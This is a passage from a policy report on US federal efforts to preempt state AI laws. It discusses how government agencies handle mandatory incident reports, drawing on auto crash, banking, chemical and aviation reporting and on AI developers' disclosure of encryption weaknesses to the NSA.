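| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | 15 U.S.C. 45, the ban on deceptive practices | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July |

The Commerce Department's list has no legal force, but two other tasks depend on it. Officials need it to decide which states lose broadband money, and the FCC's 90-day period begins only when Commerce publishes it. The Justice Department can choose its targets without the list.

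### Lawsuits against state laws

The attorney general's one-page memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026) set up the task force, with grounds for suing copied from Trump's order. The task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

The interstate commerce argument has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all the affected farmers were in other states. The preemption argument requires a federal regulation that conflicts with the state law, and few federal regulations deal with AI models.

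The department used neither argument in its first case. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law Trump had singled out in the order. The department moved to join the suit on April 24. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI’s fight against Colorado’s AI bias law* (2026) reported that the federal government had never before directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law.

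xAI attacked the Colorado law on several grounds, including vagueness and its effect on interstate commerce. The government relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts discrimination by states. As the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* explains, it objected that companies had to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, while the law excused some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The government reasoned that a company can avoid such differences only by taking race and sex into account. A law that makes developers report safety incidents treats nobody differently by race or sex, so this argument would be no use against it.

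Colorado replaced the law in May with a lighter one based on disclosure, weeks before the original was due to take effect on June 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The lawsuit may have encouraged legislators to act. But they had already postponed the law in 2025, and Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts when he signed it, so they might well have narrowed it anyway.

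xAI had less success against a law closer to a reporting requirement. It sued in December 2025 over California's AB 2013, which makes developers disclose information about their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The refusal is not a final decision, but it is a poor sign for the order's suggestion that state disclosure laws may violate the First Amendment.

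The federal government can support a company without becoming a party to its lawsuit. In August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest backing xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement presents arguments but does not bind the judge.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*, reported that a broader Super Intelligence Task Force would absorb the unit under an internal memo of October 13. The new group also leads work on AI-related crime. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI.

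That guidance could affect developers more directly than any suit against a state. Prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it and what penalty to seek. A developer that expects to face such a decision has a reason to test its controls and keep records, even though the guidance requires neither.

### Conditions on broadband grants

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021 with about $42 billion to extend internet service. After the Trump administration cut the cost of the states' construction plans, officials estimated that about $21 billion would be left over. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the leftover money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", but this did not affect their funding for building networks.

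In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. But it required conditions on federal funding to be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. When an agency sets the conditions, Congress must also have authorized them. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against Trump's first-term order withholding grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not approved the condition.

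Trump seems to have expected this objection. He told the department to explain how conflicting state AI laws threaten broadband construction and the growth of AI services that need fast networks. The second point is plausible, since a state that discourages AI services may reduce demand for bandwidth. But it is hard to see how a rule about hiring software would hinder the construction of rural broadband. The Senate's 99–1 vote against tying broadband money to AI laws would also help a state in court.

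The order's second funding provision covers other discretionary grants. Agencies must consider asking a state with a disfavored AI law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. If a state accepted a three-year grant on those terms, its attorney general could not fine a developer under the law during those three years. The state could enforce the law again once the grant ended.

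The threat of losing money has not stopped states from legislating. New York's governor signed a reporting law for frontier developers later in the month Trump issued his order. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI. A state can reasonably keep a law until it sees whether officials impose the condition and whether the condition survives in court.

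### A federal reporting standard from the FCC

The FCC, which regulates telephone, radio, television and cable companies, received the task most closely related to reporting. Trump told its chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. If the FCC adopts one, developers could owe one set of reports to the federal government instead of several to the states.

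The FCC would first need authority over AI models. Congress gave it power over communication by wire and radio, and a chatbot reaches its users over the internet, but so does almost every other modern business. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the commission could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules after deciding that it lacked authority to make such rules itself. By that reasoning, the commission can't displace state AI reporting laws unless it has authority to require the reports itself. If a court found that it didn't, both the federal standard and the preemption of state laws would fail.

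Even a quick proceeding would take time, and opponents would almost certainly sue over a final rule. State reporting duties would continue in the meantime.

### The FTC's theory of accurate AI

The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy. After a 2–0 vote, it published its proposed policy statement at the start of July 2026, almost four months late, and took comments until July 31 (FTC, 2026). At the end of August, the official record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as a proposal.

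Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out how the commission gets from those words to state AI laws:

1. AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's goals.
2. A company that secretly steers answers toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, therefore deceives its customers. Ordinary mistakes caused by technical limits don't count.
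3. A company can't defend the deception by pointing to a state law that required it.
4. Federal law preempts a state law to the extent that it requires the deception.

The last step follows if a state forces companies to deceive people, but it is much less clear that any state does. The commission accepts that a company can avoid deception by telling users what its system is designed to do. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), the commission wants those disclosures to be clear, conspicuous and repeated. A developer could therefore adjust its model to meet Colorado's requirements, tell users that it has done so, and comply with both laws.

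The government's best argument is that state laws can obstruct federal policy even when a company can obey both. It could argue that states push developers toward changes that are too technical to explain properly to users. But the FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state law, and Congress has long let states enforce their own consumer protection laws alongside it. A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation, so judges would decide the preemption question for themselves. The FTC's theory applies even less to frontier reporting laws, since a company can report an incident without changing its model's answers.

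Digital rights groups oppose the statement for other reasons too. EFF (2026) urged the commission to withdraw it, arguing that it would make officials judges of which AI answers are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment. EFF also warned that the statement's vague terms would let officials pressure developers informally. The commission would probably reply that it is policing misleading sales claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That reply works for a specific promise in an advertisement but is weaker when the commission infers the promise from what it believes users expect of a chatbot.

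### Orders to answer questions under section 6(b)

The FTC can also compel reports without relying on Trump's order. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer detailed written questions about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking any law. If a company doesn't answer, the commission can seek a court order and a daily penalty. The commission may publish what it learns, but not trade secrets.

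In January 2024 the commission used section 6(b) to study the partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers. It ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to answer questions within 45 days. The questions covered the terms of the deals, the reasons for them, and their effect on decisions such as when to release a product.

Commission staff published a report a year later, on January 17, 2025. They found that the cloud companies had gained shares of revenue and some consultation and control rights, and that the developers had committed to spend much of the investment on their partners' computing services. Staff warned that such deals could make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers and could give a cloud company sensitive information about a developer it competes with. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and soon to be chairman, dissented from part of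 the report.

The report's main result was public information about deals that the companies had kept largely private. It did not allege that anyone had broken the law, and it changed none of the contracts. Biden's survey under the Defense Production Act produced no comparable publication.

A future commission could use section 6(b) to ask frontier developers how they test their models, and this power doesn't expire as the Defense Production Act's does. The commission would have to connect its questions to consumer protection or competition. It could easily justify asking whether a company performs the safety tests it advertises, but a request for the location of every large computing cluster would be harder to justify. The Paperwork Reduction Act could also delay a study that covered most frontier developers.

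### When a safety claim is deceptive

Section 5 applies to developers' claims about safety as well as to their models' outputs. According to comments on the policy statement by Free Press (2026), a group that campaigns on media and technology policy, the commission must show that a company made a false or misleading claim, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead reasonable customers about something material. It doesn't have to show that any customer was deceived.

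Suppose a developer states on its website that outside experts test every model for biological risks before release, and then releases one that no outsider has tested. The statement is false, and the Federal Trade Commission presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety matter to customers. The developer could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that people who use a chatbot for homework don't choose it for its biological testing. A hospital or bank that bought access after reading the safety page would be a better witness for the government than those users.

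The commission has already acted on a false safety claim about an AI product. In November 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI-powered scanners detected weapons in schools. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled without paying a fine, agreed to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

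The lack of a fine is typical, because the commission usually can't impose one for a first violation of section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away its main shortcut for recovering customers' money in court. But a company that breaks a settlement order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. These orders often last 20 years and can require regular compliance reports, so a developer that makes one false claim may have to file reports for years.

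States have similar laws and have gone further than the commission against a frontier developer. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If the states win, developers will have to be more careful that their public safety claims match their internal practice.

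Some developers may respond by publishing fewer safety promises, which would leave them fewer to break and the FTC less to check. Laws that require developers to publish their safety policies prevent this. The administration's campaign against state disclosure laws could therefore leave the FTC with fewer statements to enforce.

### How far a president can direct an independent commission

Congress designed the FTC to be less subject to presidential control than a cabinet department. No more than three of its five commissioners may belong to the same party, and they serve seven-year terms. By statute, the president may remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner over policy differences.

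Trump challenged the arrangement in March 2025 by dismissing both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming they had done anything wrong. Slaughter sued, and lower courts ordered her return. In September 2025 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* to let Trump keep her out of office while it considered whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, and it heard argument that December. The interim order alone changed how the commission worked, because it showed the remaining members that they could lose their jobs for at least as long as a lawsuit took. Only two commissioners voted on the AI policy statement the following July.

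FCC commissioners have less protection from removal, because the Communications Act sets their terms but does not expressly limit removing them. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told senators in December 2025 that the commission was not an independent agency.

Presidents also exert control by choosing each commission's chairman, who directs the staff and sets the agenda. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent commissions to send important draft regulations to the White House for review, and to follow his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. In his July 2025 action plan, he told the FTC to review old settlements that might burden AI innovation. The FTC has since reversed at least one AI case in line with his policies. In December 2025 it canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

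Control over the commissioners gives the president no new power over companies. An FTC that follows every White House instruction must still prove deception under section 5, and a developer can ask a court to reject the FTC's reading of the statute. A president has much more freedom to stop the commission from acting. If the commissioners decide not to investigate a developer's false safety claim, nobody outside the agency can normally force an investigation, although state attorneys general can bring their own cases.

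## What the government does with the information it receives

The known cases of AI reporting are at two extremes. Developers answered the 2024 survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and no follow-up became public. In June 2026, Anthropic's two newest models were shut down about a day after a report from Amazon. Car makers, banks and chemical companies have filed mandatory reports for much longer, and their experience is a better guide to what happens to most reports.

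### From a filing to a decision

Follow-up is anything the government does because of a report, such as asking questions, running tests, opening an investigation, restricting a product or imposing a penalty. Six things have to go right for a report to lead to useful follow-up.

| What has to happen | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Someone competent reads the report | It sits in a database, or the reader misses the one paragraph that matters |
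| The reader can check whether it is true | Officials act on a false alarm or accept a false reassurance |
| Officials have decided beforehand how much danger calls for action | They negotiate each case from scratch, often under political pressure |
| The report reaches an office with legal power to act | The people who understand the danger can only ask for cooperation |
| That office acts | The government knew about the danger and let it continue |
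| The company learns why | It can't correct the cause, and other companies can't learn from it |

A reporting system can look sound at every stage and still lose most of its reports. If each of the six stages worked four times out of five, independently of the others, only about a quarter of serious reports would get through all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). In practice, failures tend to occur together, because an agency that lacks the staff to read reports usually can't check them either.

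### Crash reports on automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report certain crashes. The order covers fully automated systems, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, and "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. A company must report a crash if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough, for example if an airbag opened or someone went to the hospital.

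The law that lets NHTSA demand these reports also lets it order recalls, so the agency that receives the information can act on it. The law also sets a standard by requiring manufacturers to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Earlier reporting rules were much less useful for this purpose. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies filed those reports only quarterly, did not say which vehicles had automated systems, and could leave out a death if nobody had alleged a defect.

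Companies reported 522 crashes in the first ten and a half months of the order, 392 of them involving driver assistance. NHTSA opened its main investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency reviewed 956 crashes, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings meant to keep drivers attentive. The reports required by the order probably did more to help that investigation than to prompt it.

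The reports played a clearer role in October 2024, when four crash reports filed under the order led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in about 2.4 million cars. All four crashes happened when sun glare, fog, dust or similar conditions had reduced visibility, and one killed a pedestrian. Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 robotaxis in May 2025, a year after NHTSA began investigating 22 incidents, including collisions with gates and chains.

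A pattern in a few detailed reports can therefore be enough to start an investigation. The total number of reports is much harder to interpret. Tesla accounted for 273 of the first 392 reported driver-assistance crashes, but its cars transmit more crash data than most. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a manufacturer with good data transmission may report more crashes than one that depends on customers' complaints.

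Companies also don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. If one company reports 40 crashes after driving 20 million miles and another reports 10 after driving 1 million, the second has five times as many crashes per mile, but the first would look worse to anyone who saw only the reports. AI incident reports would have the same weakness, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents to report.

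NHTSA can't easily tell what companies have failed to report. In August 2025 it opened an audit of Tesla because many of the company's reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection. A first report may also be incomplete even when the company is honest, because the order requires companies to report before they have verified what happened, and NHTSA does not make them investigate further.

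Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, knew that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian but left this out of its early reports to NHTSA. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled toward the side of the road. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to review the episode found that employees had played video of the crash in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a poor connection, without pointing out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

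NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports in September 2024 and required Cruise to report in more detail for at least two years. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report, and California's utilities regulator collected $112,500. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while GM lost more than $2 billion on Cruise in 2023 alone. The suspension, which came from an office that had not received the federal reports, did far more damage than the fines.

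The Trump administration eased the order in 2025, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a note by the law firm Sidley. Some people had expected the administration to repeal it.

| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Updates | A second report within ten days | Only when the company has new information on listed points |
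| Minor crashes of fully automated vehicles | All of them | Mainly those likely to have caused more than $1,000 in damage |
| Months with no crashes | The company confirms that it has none | No report |
| Crashes that involve several companies | Each company reports | Usually only one reports |

NHTSA estimates that the changes and companies' growing experience cut the yearly paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208, or by about 39 percent. It explained that it lengthened the deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends to report within a day, but officials often didn't follow up for several days. It added that most companies contacted it directly as soon as they learned of a particularly serious crash. Duplicate reports had sometimes left officials unsure whether a crash was new.

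NHTSA probably lost little useful information through these changes. They also weaken the case for part of the AI rule that BIS proposed in 2024, which would have made developers file for seven more quarters even if they had nothing new to report. NHTSA dropped a similar requirement after almost four years.

Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* reported that the order would expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule. NHTSA has since asked the Office of Management and Budget to let it collect the reports for another three years.

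### Banks' suspicious activity reports

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of laundering money or committing certain other crimes. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau with about 300 employees. Banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 12,600 a day. Regional teams of investigators and prosecutors read some of the new reports from their areas, but most go unread until somebody searches the database for a name.

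A 2020 Government Accountability Office (GAO) report on six federal law enforcement agencies found that more than 72 percent of the personnel surveyed had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This is good evidence that investigators value the reports, but it doesn't show what share of them anyone reads.

A December 2024 GAO study found that law enforcement agencies had looked at only about 5 percent of the reports that banks filed over ten years on cash transactions over $10,000. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, reported on the use of suspicious activity reports, which are more complex. At the median bank in its survey, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of them.

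Both figures understate how much the reports help. Some agencies download the whole database and search their own copy, so FinCEN can't see which reports they open. An investigator can also read a report without contacting the bank, and a report that looks useless may become important when a second bank reports the same customer. Even if few reports are used, that isn't necessarily a failure if storing the unused reports costs little and investigators can find the right one.

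Banks bear much of the cost, however. They also have a strong incentive to file too many reports, because regulators punish them for missing a suspicious customer but rarely for sending a worthless report. FinCEN seldom tells a bank whether a report helped, and GAO recommended more feedback in 2019. Without feedback, the bank can't learn which transactions to leave out. Congress also told the Justice Department to report each year on how investigators use bank reports, but GAO found in 2022 that the department's first report lacked the necessary statistics.

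Frontier developers could send the government millions of reports about their users, though they are too few to send that many about their own models. A developer with hundreds of millions of users and a vague duty to report malicious activity, like the duty Anthropic accepted in June 2026, would be safest reporting every account that looked suspicious. Officials would then have to find the few serious cases among those reports.

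### Chemical makers' notices of substantial risk

The number of reports doesn't explain what happened at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that obtains evidence that one of its chemicals poses a substantial risk to health or the environment must tell the EPA immediately, which the agency normally interprets as within 30 days. In November 2021 The Intercept reported that companies had sent at least 1,240 such notices since January 2019. A small team of toxicologists could read all of them, since they averaged fewer than 40 a month.

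The EPA had stopped adding the notices to its public database in 2019, and The Intercept found only one of the 1,240 notices in it. Agency scientists told The Intercept that colleagues assessing the same chemicals couldn't easily find the notices and that nobody routinely evaluated them. The EPA blamed a lack of staff and money. It began publishing notices again in early 2022, after the article appeared and an organization that represents government whistleblowers sued.

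Congress requires the EPA to begin regulating a chemical, or explain publicly why it won't, within 180 days of receiving information indicating that the chemical may present a significant risk of serious or widespread harm. But the agency can't recognize that the deadline applies until someone there evaluates the information.

When a report on a chemical is published, a state regulator, a university toxicologist or another manufacturer that uses the chemical can notice what the EPA missed and ask why it has done nothing. Outsiders normally couldn't read developers' reports under the Defense Production Act, which are confidential. BIS could still publish how many reports it received, how many its staff had reviewed and how long the reviews took. The same figures from the EPA would have shown its backlog without revealing anything about a chemical.

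### The encryption weaknesses of late 2026

The most consequential reports that AI developers are known to have made were about weaknesses in encryption. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered that some widely used encryption was mathematically weaker than experts had believed. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but they cited no legal duty to report.

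The reports reached people who could understand them. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of faster progress than expected. Google had also told both agencies this, though to a lesser extent. The private conversations had been going on since the summer.

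Even experts can't always check such a finding quickly. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained why some earlier published results were easier to check than others. Anthropic's attack on a weaker version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, ran in a few hours, so anyone with the code could see that it recovered the secret keys. A result on AES, a widely used cipher, only made a known kind of attack faster. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but a human expert may still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. The secret findings of late 2026 have some outside confirmation from the British government. A news report reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) cites British officials who confirmed that the discovery exists and affects cryptography now in use.

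On December 2 the NSA told owners of national security systems, the government's classified and military networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers. The agency told operators to list the algorithms they use and identify equipment they can't update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An existing policy required new purchases for those networks to use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1. The agency also told operators to remove several unapproved cryptographic methods but did not say anyone had broken them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

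This part of the response worked fairly well. The NSA sets security rules for those networks, so it had the expertise and the authority to respond. Eight technology companies backed its call, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Outsiders can't measure how long network owners waited for the warning, because the two companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

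The NSA had much less authority over what the developers did next. According to a New York Times report summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. A Reuters story reprinted by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had also paused. One source said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

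The Reuters sources said the NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers doing sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. No general statute lets the NSA license private research in mathematics. Around 1980, it persuaded some academic cryptographers to submit papers for review before publication under a voluntary arrangement.

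Officials had also not published a threshold for a pause. The June 2026 order on voluntary review provides for a secret measure of a model's cyber capabilities, but that measure would not cover a mathematical finding. "Significant" could mean a working attack on online banking or a small theoretical improvement that no computer could exploit.

A pause improves security. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work, and a company that pauses produces less to steal. A pause also gives defenders time to replace old encryption. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". VandeHei regarded the effort as smart and proactive.

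But the time gained may be short. One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause and cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If those estimates are right, a two-month pause uses up about two-thirds of the lead. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their statement and added that early discovery gives defenders time to act. A short pause on publishing and expanding an attack therefore seems easier to justify than an open-ended pause on looking for weaknesses.

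The companies knew why the government was worried, since they had made the discoveries. Almost everyone else who depends on the affected cryptography had to guess, because the NSA did not name the weakened systems. Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian cryptography standards, had said very little, and that experts who knew more had reportedly agreed to secrecy. Some of them dropped hints online. The government and the companies issued coordinated statements on December 5 partly to calm the resulting confusion, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

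Naming the algorithm could help attackers find the weakness, so the government had a reason not to name it. But a bank with thousands of systems to update needs to know which ones to fix first. The NSA could have provided a priority list without describing the attack, and its list of methods to remove partly did this.

### Who in the government can read a report on an AI model

CAISI has tested many AI models and the safeguards on Fable 5, so VandeHei slightly overstates the case in writing that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models for dangerous behavior. The claim is probably right for code-breaking, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

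BIS has the broadest legal powers of the three but the least experience with AI models. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. It has fewer than 600 employees, who also enforce export controls around the world and handle tens of thousands of license applications a year. Its engineers and industry analysts know a great deal about chips, machine tools and aircraft parts, but few of their jobs involve testing whether a language model can help someone make a pathogen.

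CAISI's staff evaluate models but can't require a license or punish a developer. Congress set aside about $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, and it has dozens of employees. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical employees. Most federal salaries are also capped just below $200,000, far less than a frontier developer pays an experienced researcher.

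Interpreting the reports would be harder than keeping up with them. BIS expected its 2024 rule to cover at most 15 companies, which would have sent officials 60 sets of answers a year if each had filed every quarter. If a developer reported that its model scored poorly on a test about biological weapons, an expert would ask whether the testers had removed the model's safeguards, how many times they had tried each question, and whether the model had access to search tools. A non-expert might conclude that the model couldn't answer the questions when its safeguards had made it refuse.

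No single office has both this expertise and the power to act on it. BIS leaves the analysis of models to CAISI, as its head told Congress in July. This arrangement can work if CAISI sends its findings to BIS quickly and in a form BIS officials can use. A written agreement could specify which test results CAISI must send and how soon, but the government has not published one.

In practice, the office with the most expertise may end up making the decisions. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA's staff may well make better technical judgments than BIS could. But when a developer has to withdraw a model, its competitors can't learn from the decision unless the government or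 the developer discloses it.

### Whether the government should punish what companies report

Companies are less willing to admit problems to officials who may punish them. American aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about how low they could fly. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier and told their airline, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

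The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Few pilots trusted the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. Its analysts read the reports, remove identifying details, and warn people who can correct the hazards. Pilots, controllers and others have filed more than two million reports.

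A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and pilots can't use it if the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years.

Candid reports don't guarantee that an agency will act, though. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that records from October 2021 through December 2024 contained 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial plane came within about a nautical mile of each other and less than 400 feet apart in altitude, including 85 when they came far closer. The FAA had this information, along with reports of close encounters that pilots had made through voluntary programs,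 but left the helicopter route open.

The government could copy parts of the aviation reporting system for AI. Developers could report near misses to CAISI, with a legal guarantee that prosecutors and BIS would not use an honest, prompt report as the basis for a fine. Removing names would protect developers much less than it protects pilots, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and an expert could often recognize the company from the incident.

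The government can take this approach and still penalize companies for hiding information. NHTSA fined Cruise for omitting information from its reports, which gives other companies a reason to report fully. In 1991 the EPA tried a compromise, inviting chemical companies to search their files for studies they should already have reported in return for fixed penalties, capped at $1 million per company. More than 100 companies took part and turned over more than 10,000 studies. The fines were small for large manufacturers, but the EPA obtained evidence it would probably never have found on its own.

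The government can promise leniency to developers that report problems, but it can't promise to let a dangerous product stay in use. The FAA grounds an unsafe aircraft even if its manufacturer reported the defect, and officials would need the same power to suspend an AI model. A long suspension can cost a developer far more than a fine, so immunity from penalties would remove only part of its reason not to report. Officials could reduce the developer's remaining reluctance by fixing the threshold for a suspension in advance, explaining their reasons to the developer, and setting a date by which they must renew or end the suspension.

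## When reporting changes company behavior: evidence from other industries

A duty to report can change what a company does before any official reads the report, because a company that knows it will have to describe a problem may fix it first. Researchers have looked for this effect in factories, mines, water utilities and other workplaces, and have often found it. But most of the programs they studied published the information, while developers' reports under the Defense Production Act were confidential.

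### Four reasons a company might change

A reporting duty can give a company four reasons to behave differently. It may fear a penalty if the report shows that it broke a rule. It may worry that customers, workers or investors will react badly. It may learn something useful from measuring, as when a factory adds up its leaks and finds that it is wasting expensive chemicals. It may also fear that a bad record will lead lawmakers to impose stricter rules. Only the second reason requires the report to be published, because a confidential report can still lead to a penalty, reveal a problem to the company or give officials grounds for a new rule.

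Economists usually analyze penalties with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968 to explain crime. In its simplest form, a company compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it expects to avoid:

expected cost = probability of action × size of the consequence

A hypothetical example shows how much the consequence matters. A developer with a 50 percent chance of paying a $10,000 fine, the maximum under the Defense Production Act, faces an expected cost of $5,000. If it instead faced a 2 percent chance that officials would suspend one of its models for 18 days, and the model earned $20 million a day, the suspension would cost $360 million. The expected cost would be $7.2 million, 1,440 times that of the fine. A $1 million safety test that halved the chance of suspension would reduce the expected cost by $3.6 million. If the fine were the only risk, the test would cost far more than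 it could save.

In this model, a severe consequence can also discourage honest reporting. Suppose the developer has found a flaw that officials don't know about, and reporting it would create that 2 percent chance of suspension. Reporting would cost $7.2 million on average, while hiding the flaw would cost $5,000, so a developer that cared only about money would hide it. The government could change that by treating concealment more harshly than the flaw. If officials had a 50 percent chance of discovering a hidden flaw, and then suspended the AI model one time in ten, hiding it would carry a 5 percent chance of suspension. That risk would cost the developer $18 million on average, so reporting would be cheaper.

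Real companies rarely know these probabilities, and their managers care about things other than money, such as staying out of prison. The model is still useful for comparing programs, because some programs that changed companies' behavior carried almost no fine.

### When outsiders can read the report

The best-known American example is the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must estimate how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the EPA publishes the figures for each site. The inventory sets no limit on releases, but reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) describes the inventory as perhaps the most studied pollution disclosure rule and notes that journalists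 and environmentalists concentrated on the worst performers. The economist James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of about $4 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989.

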